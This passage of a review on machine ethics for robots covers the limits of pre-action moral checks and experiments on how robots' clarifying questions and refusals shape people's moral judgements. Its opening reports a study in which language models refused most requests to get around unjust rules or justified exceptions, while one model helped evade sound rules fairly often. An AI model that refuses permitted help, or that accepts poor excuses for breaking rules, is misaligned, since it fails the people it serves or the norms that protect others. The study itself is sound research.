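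Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and another language model, GPT-5.4, classified the answers. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these classifications and almost always agreed with GPT-5.4 about whether an answer had helped. The models declined to help in 75.4% of the 19,430 responses about rules that didn't deserve compliance. They distinguished these rules from sound ones to some extent, helping in 24.6% of responses compared with 4.2% for sound rules. Among the requests about rules that didn't deserve compliance, those involving a justified exception got the least help, at 22.7%.

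Many of the requests involved knowledge that could be dangerous for other reasons, but the models still declined 59.6% of the requests that didn't. GPT-5.4 judged that in more than half of their refusals, the models had considered whether the rule was defensible and declined anyway. This finding is less reliable because the reviewers found that GPT-5.4 credited models with such reasoning too often.

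The 75.4% also includes answers that offered sympathy, general information or legal routes without helping the user break the rule. Pattison and colleagues excluded requests for help with a complaint or with finding a lawyer, so a model that suggested either still counted as refusing. Some people would call that a reasonable answer to a tenant with an unfair landlord.

None of these models was controlling a robot, and the rules applied to the user. The study is still relevant to a design like Scheutz and Malle's, in which a separate moral reasoner can authorise a forbidden action when refusing would be worse. If a language model took that role, it would have to tell good reasons for an exception from bad ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the requests about bad rules or justified exceptions, so a reasoner like them would seldom authorise the painkiller. Grok-4 helped with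 58.0% of those requests, but also with 33.5% of the requests to evade sound rules, so a reasoner like it would often accept a poor excuse.

### The case for fixed rules

One advantage of fixed rules is that people can read them before the robot goes into service. A care home can see that its robot will never give medication without permission, and decide whether to accept the consequences. Users also can't talk the robot out of the rule. Nallur (2020) notes in the survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that satisfying a constraint gives mathematical certainty that the system will never reach a particular state. That certainty holds only as far as the model matches the world. Software that enforces such constraints can also report which one blocked an action, as the planner did in the washroom.

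Rules that assign numbers to outcomes are harder to inspect than lists, because a person would probably notice if "destroy" were missing from a list but might not notice a misplaced minus sign. In Nallur's view, the numerical values that Vanderelst and Winfield gave their robot made its ethics "extremely fragile", because a small typing error could reverse its priorities.

Nallur objects to rules written in advance mainly because designers can't foresee every situation, and a robot will cope badly with the ones they missed. Adding more rules creates another problem. Malle and colleagues warn that comparing every possible action with every norm could quickly lead to a "computational explosion". They suggest that a robot should first compare a new goal with the short list of things it is supposed to do in its current context. If the goal isn't on that list, the robot could say so and ask. For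 the longer term, they favour starting a robot with a set of legal, moral and social norms and letting it learn more from instruction, observation and people's disapproval. Observation alone would teach it few prohibitions, because obeying a prohibition usually involves no visible behaviour.

Designers can also allow exceptions without giving up inspection. They could write the exception into the rule, so that the care robot may give a named painkiller, up to a fixed dose, if it has been unable to reach the supervisor for ten minutes. Anyone could read that rule in advance, but it would help only in situations that someone had thought of. Scheutz and Malle's override could cover unforeseen ones. When the moral reasoner authorises a forbidden action, the robot performs it once and the action stays on the forbidden list. The software records which alternatives it looked for and where it proposed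 an override, so the supervisor can review the decision once the connection is back.

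## What a passed check proves and which failures it misses

Whatever moral rules a robot has, its software can only apply them in advance to a predicted future. Suppose it simulates getting the plastic vase and finds no forbidden action or state. Nothing on the forbidden list will then happen in the real room, provided that:

- the robot's beliefs about the room are correct when it starts;
- each action has all the effects stated in its post-conditions and no others;
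- every step succeeds;
- nobody else changes anything that matters to the plan;
- the robot carries out the plan it simulated.

The argument for this guarantee goes one step at a time. The simulated room matches the real one at the start because the robot's beliefs are correct. Each step preserves the match because the step succeeds, it has only its stated effects, and nobody interferes. Since the simulated room never enters a forbidden state, the real one doesn't either.

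The guarantee covers only what is on the list. To conclude that the robot will do nothing wrong, one would also have to assume that the list is complete.

Other machine ethics systems have the same kind of guarantee. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, a program that chooses between plans for unmanned aircraft. A separate planner labels each plan with the collisions it would cause and the rules of the air it would break, and ETHAN ranks the plans by an ethical policy. Its developers used model checking, which examines every state a program can reach, to prove that ETHAN picks a plan that violates a principle only when every other available plan is worse. But if the planner overlooks a collision, ETHAN can choose the plan that causes it without contradicting the proof.

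Dennis and Fisher found that case studies of such systems either gathered evidence in very simple ways or gave the systems the facts directly. An early "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which vetoed attacks that would have broken the laws of war, was designed on the stated assumption that the weapon could identify targets accurately.

### When one assumption fails

The robot's beliefs can be wrong because it hasn't seen something. In Jackson and Williams's example, the robot can't see a third vase and merely brings the wrong vase. But if the hidden vase stands just behind the plastic one, the robot's arm could knock it over. The simulation can't predict this damage because it doesn't include the hidden vase.

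The robot's beliefs can also be wrong about things it has seen. The rule in the demonstration forbids getting object3, so if the vision software confuses the two vases, the robot could pick up the fragile one while its records show it holding the plastic one. Repeating the check during execution wouldn't help if it used the same records.

An action can have effects that its post-conditions leave out. If the plastic vase is full of water, the robot may tip it while lifting and soak the papers underneath. The post-condition, that the robot has the vase, is still true.

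The check can miss harms that depend on what other people do, because it simulates only the robot's own actions. A child sitting on the sofa stays there throughout the simulation, but in the real room the child may run into the robot while it is carrying hot soup.

The robot may also change its plan after the check. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a control system in which a model that interprets text and images chooses one action, observes the result and then chooses the next. This lets a robot adapt when, for example, a door that was open during planning is now closed. If the robot with the soup needs a free hand to open that door, it might put the soup on the floor, within the child's reach, which wasn't part of the plan it had checked. DIARC's goal manager would check the new step before starting it, but would reject it only if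 a rule covered hot liquids on the floor.

Even if the simulation is accurate, a rule may be missing. In the demonstration, the robot is free to get either notebook. If the red one is somebody's diary, no rule stops the robot from bringing it to a visitor. Adding a privacy rule would not be enough, because the software would also need a way to tell when the rule applied. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulating how information spreads would reveal privacy risks in a small group, such as a family and its health workers. They also argue that simulation is a poor way to find risks to people's free will. They suggest that a home robot might confirm that a smoker understands the dangers and then let them smoke without interfering. The robot could check the smoker's understanding by asking, but not by simulating its own movements.

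A misheard command can also make the robot refuse when it should act. Suppose the robot is pushing a wheelchair down a ramp when someone says "brake" and the speech recogniser outputs "break". The robot has a rule against breaking things, so it refuses and explains why while the wheelchair keeps rolling. Refusing involves nothing on the forbidden list, but the passenger needed the robot to brake.

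Harm can also build up over several orders, since Clarify takes one utterance at a time. Each simulation starts from the current state of the world, so the check takes some account of earlier orders. If the robot has put a towel on a heater and someone then tells it to switch the heater on, a rule against a towel being on a hot heater would stop it. But a rule that limits each order of painkillers to two tablets would allow four such orders in an hour. To prevent that, the robot would need to keep a running total, and the rule would need to limit that total. Someone could still get round the rule by giving half the orders to a second robot.

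### Conditions that nobody can list

Research on the logic of action suggests that a designer who added a pre-condition after each new failure would never finish. Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* traces the name of this difficulty to a 1977 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy and explains it with a standard example. A car won't start if there is a potato in its tailpipe, but nobody checks for one before driving. If "no potato in the tailpipe" were a pre-condition, a robot would have to look every time, and the designer would still have countless other obstacles to list.

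Checking also takes time, so a longer list of conditions makes some results less reliable. Thielscher points out that the pipe could become blocked while the driver is walking to the front door. If a robot checked a thousand conditions at one second each, the first result would be more than sixteen minutes old when it turned the key.

A finite list can cover every obstacle if one of its entries is general enough. In simplified form, Thielscher's rule for a robot stacking toy blocks is:

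can move block ⇔ block is clear ∧ destination is clear ∧ ¬abnormal(block) ∧ ¬abnormal(gripper)

The last two conditions cover glue, a jammed gripper, a flat battery and obstacles that nobody has thought of. No sensor can confirm that nothing is abnormal, so the software assumes this by default and withdraws the assumption if it gets contrary evidence, such as a report that someone has glued the block to the table.

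In *Circumscription*, McCarthy formalised this kind of reasoning, in which a program concludes that the only objects with some property are the ones it can show to have it. He added that a program that has made a plan on that basis might carry it out immediately or first look for more facts that could require changing it. A robot using Clarify acts immediately when only one reading passes.

Assuming as little abnormality as possible can also lead to bad predictions. Suppose a robot is going to glue a block to the table and then try to move it. The gluing should work and the move should fail. That outcome includes one abnormality, a block that won't move. But the logic also permits an outcome in which the gluing fails for no reason and the robot then moves the block. Both outcomes have one abnormality, so counting abnormalities doesn't favor the expected one. Thielscher's solution is to assume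 that abnormalities without a known cause don't occur. Since there is no known cause for the gluing to fail, the software predicts that it will work and that the glue will keep the block from moving. This gives more sensible predictions, but an unknown obstacle can still make them wrong.

### Effects of effects

Listing an action's effects is difficult for similar reasons. Researchers call this the ramification problem. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) gives the example of someone flipping a switch. The only direct effect is that the switch changes position. But this turns off a light, and someone in the darkened room walks into a chair. The chair falls into a television, which implodes and sets off the fire alarm.

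Writing all the indirect effects into an action's description quickly makes it enormous, because the effects depend on the circumstances. Suppose the switch belongs to n circuits, each with a bulb and a second switch, and each bulb lights only when both its switches are on. According to Thielscher, describing every effect of flipping the shared switch takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, one for each combination of positions of all the switches. With ten circuits, that is 2,048 laws for one action. In the worst case, adding a new connection means rewriting all of them.

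Thielscher proposes writing each causal link separately, such as "turning on switch 1 causes the light to come on if switch 2 is on". The software first works out the action's direct effect. It then applies the links one at a time, each to the result of the last, until the predicted state fits the general laws it was given. With this method, ten circuits need only a few short rules each.

A robot with rules like these could predict the wet papers if someone had written that water from a tipped vase wets whatever is below it. The rules make it practical to represent the links a designer knows about, but the software can't follow a link that nobody has given it. The accident with the television depends on a person being in the room and on where the chair stands. However many such details a designer includes, another could start a different chain of events.

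The software also has to stop predicting consequences at some point. As a rough guide, Thielscher suggests that one predicted change should cover everything that happens until someone could step in. A robot that follows this guide may approve putting a vase near the edge of a table, even though the vase will fall when somebody slams the door an hour later.

### Success is not certain

Even a complete list of effects describes only what happens when an action succeeds. Suppose a robot's plan has five steps: drive to the shelf, reach for the vase, grasp it, drive back and hand it over. If each step works 98% of the time once the earlier ones have worked, the chance that all five succeed is

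0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

The robot will therefore fail about one time in ten, although the check treats success as certain. With twenty such steps, the chance of success falls to about 67%.

Wang and colleagues calculate how much a robot can gain by detecting failures and trying again. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and an evaluator judges each attempt correctly with probability α. The robot tries again whenever the evaluator reports a failure, which happens with probability r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α. The chance that the step ends in a success that the evaluator recognises, within k attempts, is

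p* = pα(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r)

If each attempt works 85% of the time, the evaluator is right 90% of the time, and the robot gets five attempts, the formula gives a success rate of about 98% for each step. A five-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 44% when the robot gets only one attempt per step.

The formula assumes that every attempt starts from the same conditions. That is reasonable when a gripper has missed an object, but not when the robot has smashed a vase. A second attempt can also do harm when the first one worked, for example by giving a resident a second tablet. With the same figures, the first attempt succeeds and the evaluator wrongly reports a failure 8.5% of the time.

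DIARC's own estimates of success do account for failure, and Frasca and colleagues showed that a robot can make them before, during and after a task. *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* describes another method that predicts in real time how well a robot will perform. Its case studies involved two simulated robots navigating and a real one arranging blocks on a table in a set order.

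Clarify could use such estimates to ask for confirmation when a plan is likely to fail. But the chance of success doesn't show how bad a failure would be. A 90% chance of success is good enough for fetching a sponge but not for carrying a pan of boiling oil past a child.

Repeated simulation could estimate the chance of harm directly. At each step of a run, the software would choose at random between success and the known ways of failing. It would then count the runs that reached a forbidden state. If none of 3,000 runs did, the chance of harm would be below one in a thousand, with about 95% confidence. But this figure would apply only to the simulated room. More runs would not reveal a way of failing that nobody had programmed in.

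### Harmless failures, harmful failures and stopping partway

Jackson and Williams mention a fall as a reason a robot might fail to carry out an order that passed the check. If the robot falls in an empty corridor on the way to the vase, the person may only go without the vase, but if it falls on someone while carrying the vase, it could injure them.

Thielscher draws a related distinction between an action that the robot can't perform, perhaps because its gripper is stuck, and one that it performs with the wrong result, as when it drops the block. A stuck gripper often just leaves the task undone, while a dropped block puts the world in a state that the simulation didn't cover. If one in ten failures causes damage, the five-step plan would cause damage about 1% of the time, and a robot that carried out twenty such plans a day would cause damage about once every five days.

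Stopping partway can prevent some of this. If the robot reaches the shelf and recognises that the vase is the fragile one, it can leave it there. Once the vase is broken, stopping only prevents further damage.

Some tasks are also more dangerous half done than finished or never started. A robot that stops while lifting a patient from a bed to a chair leaves the patient in the air. A designer would need to give the robot a safe way to stop at each stage, such as lowering the patient back onto the bed. The software would also have to check that this was still possible, because the bed might have rolled away.

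A robot can stop in time only if it notices the problem. Wang and colleagues contrast programs that write and test software, which get an error message when a command fails, with robots, which have to work out from their sensors whether the gripper is holding the cup or the cup has slipped. Thea therefore runs its evaluator after every manipulation. The evaluator can help the robot recover from a bad grasp, but it runs too late to prevent the cup from falling.

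### Trusting the speaker

Jackson and Williams claim that assuming good faith can't lead the robot to accept an impermissible command. This is true whoever gives the order if "impermissible" means that the robot's rules reject the command in simulation, but not if it means morally wrong, because a missing rule or an omitted side effect can let a harmful interpretation through. A malicious speaker who knew about the gap could use it deliberately.

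The speaker's intentions can also affect whether an action is right. It is fine to hand a kitchen knife to someone chopping onions, but not to someone in the middle of a fight. If the rules mention only the robot's actions and the resulting states, both orders pass the check. The assumption of good faith contributes to the mistake, because a robot that considered why the person wanted the knife might have refused.

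The chance that a harmful reading passes the check also grows with the number of readings. Suppose every reading of an order is harmful, and the check misses each one independently with a probability of 2%. With two readings, the chance that at least one passes is about 4%. With twenty readings, it is about 33%, including a 27% chance that exactly one passes. When exactly one passes, the robot acts on it without asking.

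The misses probably wouldn't be independent in practice, since one missing rule could affect every reading. All twenty harmful readings would then pass, and the robot would ask which one the person meant. But when nineteen readings fail and one passes, a designer should consider that the check may have missed a problem with the one that passed. That possibility is a reason for the robot to ask before it acts, in addition to the doubt about whether the speaker meant that reading.

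Very vague orders weaken the guarantee in other ways. If each simulation takes a tenth of a second, checking a thousand readings of an order takes a hundred seconds, and the room may have changed by then. If the robot saves time by simulating only the three most likely readings, the guarantee covers only those three. If the person replies that they meant something else, the robot has to check that reading before it accepts the order.

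### Whether logic sets a further limit

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, argue that a machine can be unable to find the right action even when it has all the relevant information. They first discuss several versions of the trolley problem. In one, a villain is pulling a lever to send a trolley towards some workers, and an observer can stop her only by shooting her. The lever has rusted in place, so the shot would injure the villain needlessly, but the observer doesn't know this.

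In the last version, the villain, who claims to have reformed, has written the control software for a railway switch and handed over its full code. The robot holding her in custody must release her if the software is safe, but not if some input could make the software send a train onto a track where people are working.

The argument rests on the halting problem. No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's code and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own code. D then does the opposite: it runs forever if H predicts a stop, and stops if H predicts that the program will run forever. Given its own code, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

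The villain also promises that her software always finishes in time proportional to the length of its input. Englert and colleagues prove that the robot's task remains impossible even with this guarantee. For any program B with a fixed input, someone could write switch software that reads a signal of length n, runs B for n steps, and directs the train at the workers only if B has stopped by then. This software always finishes quickly, but some signal sends the train at the workers if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could judge all such software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem.

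This argument doesn't apply to a finite plan such as the one for getting the vase. The plan has a known starting state and a fixed number of steps, each with listed effects, so the software can work through the steps, compare each state with the forbidden list, and finish. Englert and colleagues note that running a program step by step will reveal that it stops, if it does. The hard part is detecting that a program will never stop, and a five-step plan always ends. Uncertainty about the starting state adds work but doesn't make the task impossible. If the robot is unsure of ten yes-or-no facts, the software can simulate the plan from each of the 1,024 possible starting states.

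The argument could apply if a plan contained arbitrary program code that might loop forever, or if someone wanted a general method for proving that a robot's entire software would never do anything forbidden, whatever anyone told it. A similar limit affects the problem Scheutz and Malle raised of working out whether a harmless-looking state implies a forbidden one. In a sufficiently expressive logic, no program can always decide whether one statement follows from others. A robot could stop reasoning after a fixed time, but it might then miss the implication that mattered.

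Even in these cases, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the cases in which a machine must fail might be rare and contrived, and they leave open how often they would arise in practice. They recommend that producers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. They also want the machines to keep tamper-proof logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can work out what went wrong in an accident.

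## Experiments on robots that ask before they judge

A robot can mislead people even when its moral check gives the right answer, if it asks a clarifying question before running the check. Jackson and Williams give the example of a person who tells a robot to punch "the student" when there are two students. The robot asks whether the person means Alice or Bob. When the person chooses Alice, the robot refuses and explains that punching her is forbidden. By asking the question, the robot implied that it was willing to punch one of the students. Its refusal mentions only Alice, so the person might still expect it to punch Bob.

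The problem arises because, before Clarify, DIARC asked its question first and applied the moral rules afterwards. *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (Williams, Jackson and Lockshin, 2018) points out that the rules couldn't be applied any earlier, because the software wasn't yet considering any action.

Asking early is sensible for most orders. Jackson notes that if there are two cups on a table, asking which one is meant is probably much less trouble than correcting a mistaken physical action. Designers who tested their robots on cups and balls had little reason to notice what asking which person to punch would imply.

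### What the question implies

Jackson and Williams explain the implication with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which people assume that their conversation partner is cooperating. Cooperating involves following certain maxims. The maxim of relation is to offer or request only information relevant to the conversation at that moment. The maxim of quantity is to offer or request as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.

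A robot that would refuse to punch any student does not need to know which one the person means. The question therefore breaks both maxims, since it requests information that is irrelevant and more than the conversation requires. But a listener who assumes that the robot is cooperating will look for a reason for the question. The most obvious reason is that the answer will affect what the robot does, which means that it would punch at least one of the students.

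Williams and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that speakers implicitly claim to be truthful about their intentions. On their account, "Do you mean the red mug or the blue mug?" is truthful only if the speaker intends to bring one of the mugs. But the robot's software has no such plan yet. It asks because it must identify what "the mug" refers to before it can finish processing the sentence.

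People can also ask such questions without being willing to help. A teacher who hears a pupil threaten to hit "that boy" may ask which boy in order to protect him. Grice's maxims give listeners reason to think only that the answer matters for some purpose, which they have to work out from the situation. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether people take a robot's question as a sign of willingness.

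The researchers worried that people might misjudge the robot and lose trust in it, even though it would never have obeyed, and that they might start to see the action itself as more acceptable. Communities maintain their norms partly by following and enforcing them, and earlier research had found that people to some extent treat robots as moral actors. A robot that seems willing to break a norm could therefore weaken that norm, much as a person could.

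### Two studies with written scenarios

Williams and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of the 47 who completed every question. Participants first read that robots should behave ethically, then imagined a robot with "rudimentary ethical training" in front of two computers, which the text described as important laboratory equipment.

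Participants answered three questions on scales from 1 to 7. Next, they imagined telling the robot "Destroy the computer" and hearing it reply, "Do you mean the one on the left or the one on the right?" They then answered the same questions again.

| Question | Average before | Average after | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the robot believe it permissible to destroy one of the computers? | 3.13 | 4.62 | 1319 |
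| Would the robot comply if asked to destroy one? | 4.15 | 5.17 | 1099 |
| Would it be permissible for the robot to destroy one? | 2.38 | 3.83 | 1069 |

A Bayes factor is how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than its rival. Here, the hypothesis was that ratings would rise, and the rival was that they would stay the same or fall. By convention, researchers call a Bayes factor above 100 extreme evidence. It does not measure the size of the change, which averaged between 1 and 1.5 points on each scale.

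Before reading the robot's question, participants were already slightly inclined to think the robot would comply, as their average rating was above 4, the middle of the scale. Afterwards, their average rating of whether the act was permissible was still just below the middle. On average, they had become less sure that destroying a computer was wrong, but they hadn't come to approve of it. Their permissibility ratings also became more varied, with the standard deviation rising from 1.85 to 2.38, so some people probably changed their minds much more than others.

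This study had no control group. Participants answered the same questions before and after one short exchange, in a session that lasted about four minutes, and they may have guessed that the exchange was meant to change their answers. Williams and colleagues argued that the first round of questions might make people think about whether destroying computers was wrong, but wouldn't prepare them for the robot's reply.

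Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, acknowledged that ratings might have risen because of what this particular question implied, because the robot asked any question at all, or because people answered twice. They therefore ran a second written study with 60 new participants. The 29 people in the control group imagined telling the robot to inspect the computer, and the other 31 imagined telling it to destroy the computer. The robot then asked whether it should inspect, or destroy, the computer on the left or the one on the right. Both groups rated the permissibility of destroying a computer before and after this exchange.

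Ratings rose more in the group that read about destroying the computer. The Bayes factor for this difference was 9397.6 for the view that participants ascribed to the robot and 106.8 for their own view. Jackson and Williams also compared the final ratings while taking the first ones into account. When the analysis included which exchange people had read, the data fit about 1,572 times better for the view ascribed to the robot and about 31.5 times better for participants' own view. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that people misjudged the robot than that they changed their own moral judgement.

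The control group makes it unlikely that just any clarifying question would have had this effect. But the two groups read different orders as well as different replies. A participant who imagines a person saying "Destroy the computer" might conclude that the computer is worthless, whatever the robot says next.

### The same question on video

*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) repeated the comparison with videos of a real robot, Pepper, a 1.2-metre-tall humanoid made by SoftBank Robotics. Jackson and Williams excluded two people who couldn't identify the robot they had just watched, which left 58 participants, 29 in each group.

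Participants first watched a 15-second video in which a person asks Pepper whether Dan's experiment is still running. Pepper answers that it has been running all night and gestures to one of two computers, which let participants see that the computers mattered. They then rated whether it would be permissible for Pepper to knock one over, and whether Pepper would think so. In a second video, the person tells Pepper either to inspect the computer or to knock it over, and Pepper asks which of the two to inspect or knock over. Participants then gave both ratings again.

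Again, ratings rose more in the group that saw the troubling exchange. The Bayes factor for this difference was 331.1 on the view participants ascribed to the robot and 309.6 on their own view. The difference was about one standard deviation on both questions, which researchers usually consider large. If the changes in ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the "knock over" group raised their rating more than about 85% of the "inspect" group did.

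With so few participants, the true effect could be moderate or very large. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model, ran from about 0.45 to 1.6 standard deviations for the robot's supposed view. It was nearly the same for participants' own view. Age, gender and experience with robots made no noticeable difference.

Jackson and Williams also analysed the 2019 data as a replication of their controlled written study. They calculated how much better the new data fit the effect sizes that study had made plausible than they fit no effect. The Bayes factors were 1773.8 for the view participants attributed to the robot and 2103.5 for participants' own view.

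Jackson and Williams also compared the two studies directly and found that people who watched the exchange about knocking over a computer responded much like those who had read about destroying one. The Bayes factor for a difference was 0.3, meaning the data were about three times as likely if there was no difference, which is only modest evidence. In the written study, participants imagined giving the order themselves, while in the videos they watched somebody else give it. Jackson and Williams suggest that a robot may influence bystanders as much as it influences the person talking to it, but they say this needs more research. Neither study included anyone who actually talked to a robot.

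The video study has the same weakness as the controlled written one, because the groups heard different commands. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request, rather than the robot's reply, might have raised the ratings. They also mention that repeated exposure to the idea of knocking over a computer might have raised them. Both groups answered questions about it twice, but only one group also heard about it in the second video.

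The researchers also considered whether participants might have thought knocking over a computer was acceptable in some cases, such as when it was already broken. They don't think this was a problem, because participants clearly considered it impermissible in the first round, with an average rating of around 2. But participants gave those ratings before they heard the order. If somebody who works in a lab tells a robot to knock over a computer, viewers might take the order as a sign that the computer is no longer needed.

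### Testing the new reply

The experiment in the 2022 article avoids this problem because both groups heard the same order. Jackson and Williams recruited 81 people online, excluded one who failed an attention check, and showed each of the other 80 one of two videos. In both, a person arrives at an office, and Pepper says nobody else is there yet. The person decides they deserve a bonus for being the only one at work, and asks Pepper to steal the cash box.

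In the control video, Pepper asks whether the person wants it to steal the green cash box or the red one. In the other video, Pepper says it believes it can't steal either box because "steal" is a forbidden action. The people in the videos were following a script, but Pepper's last line in each was the exact output of DIARC's software. Given the same order and the same rule against stealing, the older version produced the question and Clarify produced the refusal.

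Participants then answered a standard set of five questions about how intelligent the robot seemed. They also used sliders to rate whether it would be morally permissible for the robot to comply, whether the robot would think so, and whether its reply was appropriate. All four results went in the direction that Jackson and Williams had predicted:

- People who heard the refusal rated Pepper as more intelligent (Bayes factor 797.6).
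- They considered its reply more appropriate (7691.4).
- They thought it less permissible for Pepper to steal the cash box (18.7).
- They thought Pepper would regard stealing it as less permissible (12924.4).

A Bayes factor of 18.7 would make someone who had given a prediction a 50% chance of being true about 95% confident in it. Each of the other three results would make that person more than 99.8% confident in the corresponding prediction. The weakest evidence therefore concerns participants' own moral judgement, although Jackson and Williams regard a robot's influence on this as one of the most serious problems with the older system. This evidence may be weaker because "steal", unlike "knock over", already implies wrongdoing, so the robot's reply is less likely to change anyone's mind.

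The largest Bayes factor is the least surprising, because people in one group had just heard Pepper call stealing forbidden. Their ratings of the view they attributed to Pepper show mainly that they understood the sentence. Those ratings still matter for judging the older system, because the software had the same rule against stealing in both videos, and people who heard only the question had no way to learn about the rule.

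Since the order was the same in both videos, it can't explain the differences between the groups. But participants gave no ratings before watching, and the study had no third group, so the question may have made stealing seem more acceptable, or the refusal may have made it seem less so. Jackson and Williams allow for both possibilities when they conclude that their method reinforced the norm or at least avoided weakening it. The earlier studies suggest that the question does some harm, but in those studies the order might have been responsible. A third group whose video ended before Pepper replied to the order would help to separate the two effects.

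### The refusal that the control group never heard

The control video also ended early. In a full conversation, the person would presumably have chosen a box, and Pepper would have refused to steal it. Jackson and Williams accept that these two turns might have reduced the differences between the groups, but they don't think the differences would have disappeared. The person would still have been misled for a moment, and refusing to steal one cash box doesn't mean the robot would refuse to steal the other.

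The researchers add that even if the extra turns did remove the misunderstanding, their method would still reach the refusal two turns sooner, which they expect would make the robot seem more intelligent and less frustrating to use. They say that changing the experiment to test these predictions would be straightforward.

Their point about the other box may be weaker for Pepper than for the robot that refused to punch Alice. If Pepper gave the same kind of reason as the robot that refused to destroy the mug, it would say that it couldn't steal the green box because stealing is forbidden. That reason would also apply to the red box, so people who heard the whole conversation might no longer think that Pepper was willing to steal.

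The question could still do harm before then. The person might leave the room or talk to someone else before answering, and a bystander might hear only the first part. The written studies and the 2019 videos also stopped at the robot's question. All four experiments therefore measured what people thought when a misunderstanding was most likely, but not how much of that misunderstanding would remain after the robot refused.

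### Ratings, behaviour and moral verdicts

Participants didn't interact with a robot in any of these experiments. Jackson and Williams avoided it in 2022 because it would have been unethical to ask people to request something they believed to be immoral. Written scenarios also keep the results from depending on one robot's appearance or voice. But people respond differently to robots that they read about, watch or meet, so the effect might be larger or smaller in a real office.

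The experiments also covered only offences against property, namely destroying a computer, knocking one over and stealing a cash box. The researchers' examples of the problem include punching a student and running someone over, but they didn't test orders to injure people. In the 2019 study, they avoided personal injury partly because it might have reminded participants of traumatic experiences. If people's views about injury are harder to shift, the effect on their own norms would be smaller.

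Participants gave their ratings immediately after the exchange. Jackson lists several questions this leaves open, such as how long the influence lasts, whether it continues after people leave the room, and whether it depends on how many people are present. The ratings also don't show whether the influence affects what people do. Someone who moves a slider slightly towards "permissible" may be no more likely to damage a computer or let a robot damage one. Jackson suggests studying people and robots in the same room, where researchers could observe behaviour and interview participants.

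Interviews could also reveal what people infer from the question. Jackson mentions three possibilities: that damaging important equipment is acceptable, that the robot thinks the computers aren't important, or that its creator had a good reason to make it able to knock them over. Only the first would clearly weaken the norm. Someone who draws the second conclusion and trusts the robot may still believe just as firmly that damaging valuable equipment is wrong, but no longer think these computers are valuable. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to designers because telling people that the computers are in use could correct a mistake about their value, but wouldn't help much if people had come to care less about damage.

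The experiments also can't show whether robots have any special influence, because none of them included a human colleague for comparison. Grice's maxims apply to people too, so a human colleague who asked "the green one or the red one?" would also seem willing to steal. Jackson and Williams also don't know whether a voice assistant with no body, such as Apple's Siri, would have the same effect.

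The same laboratory at the Colorado School of Mines ran all four experiments, recruiting people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Williams and colleagues cite research suggesting that the typical Mechanical Turk participant had already taken part in more than 300 studies. Such people may be good at guessing what researchers hope to find, especially when they answer the same questions twice. This is less of a concern in the 2022 experiment because each person gave only one set of ratings. A replication by another team, with people who rarely take part in research, would reduce the concern further.

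The 2022 experiment tested the robot's speech, not whether its moral verdicts are correct. Jackson and Williams chose an order that was plainly wrong and gave the software a rule against it, so the correct verdict was known in advance. The ratings also don't show that simulation is necessary, since a program that only searched each order for the word "steal" could have made Pepper say the same thing. Without the rule against stealing, a robot that knew how to take the boxes would have asked which one to steal, even with Clarify.

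## Studies of robot refusals and of how people answer them

After the check rejects an order, the robot's dialogue software has to word the refusal, and the person may then argue. Clarify passes on only the rejected interpretation of the order and the reason it failed. This isn't enough to determine how firmly the robot should refuse, which of two reasons it should mention, or what it should do if the person disagrees.

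### What the dialogue software needs to know

The dialogue component that Briggs and Scheutz built for DIARC finds its reasons by querying other components in a fixed order. First it asks the goal manager for a stored action that would carry out the order. If there is none, the robot replies, "Sorry, I do not know how to do that." Otherwise the component checks whether the robot's beliefs support adopting the goal, given the speaker's authority and any danger. If they don't, a hand-written function looks up the facts responsible. If the robot adopts the goal and then fails, the goal manager can supply a record such as

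failureReason(movedOneMeter(self), ahead(noSupport))

The dialogue component turns this record into "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." Without the record, the robot can only reply, "Sorry, I cannot do that."

Briggs and colleagues argue that for a robot to word a refusal well, its moral reasoner would have to report how important the norm is and how badly the order would break it, since stealing a French fry and stealing money break the same norm to different extents. It would also have to estimate whether the speaker knew the order was wrong and how sure the robot is of its own judgement. An unsure robot should soften its reply or ask a question first.

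The robot must also choose whether to criticise the action or the person for requesting it, since asking someone else to do wrong is itself wrong. Criticising the person assigns more blame, and a group may not tolerate that from a robot with low standing. Briggs and colleagues expect the best wording to depend also on who is listening and how much time there is.

They concede that existing methods of moral reasoning can't always give a precise reason or measure how serious a violation would be. DIARC's flat list can't, though the scale of norm strengths that Malle and colleagues proposed would supply part of what is missing.

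### Matching the wording to the offence

In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Jackson, Wen and Williams tested whether a robot's refusal should be harsher when the request is worse. They started from politeness theory, which holds that people want others to approve of them and their wishes. A moral refusal expresses disapproval of what the person wanted, which threatens the person's public self-image, or "face". They hypothesized that this threat should be proportional to the offence.

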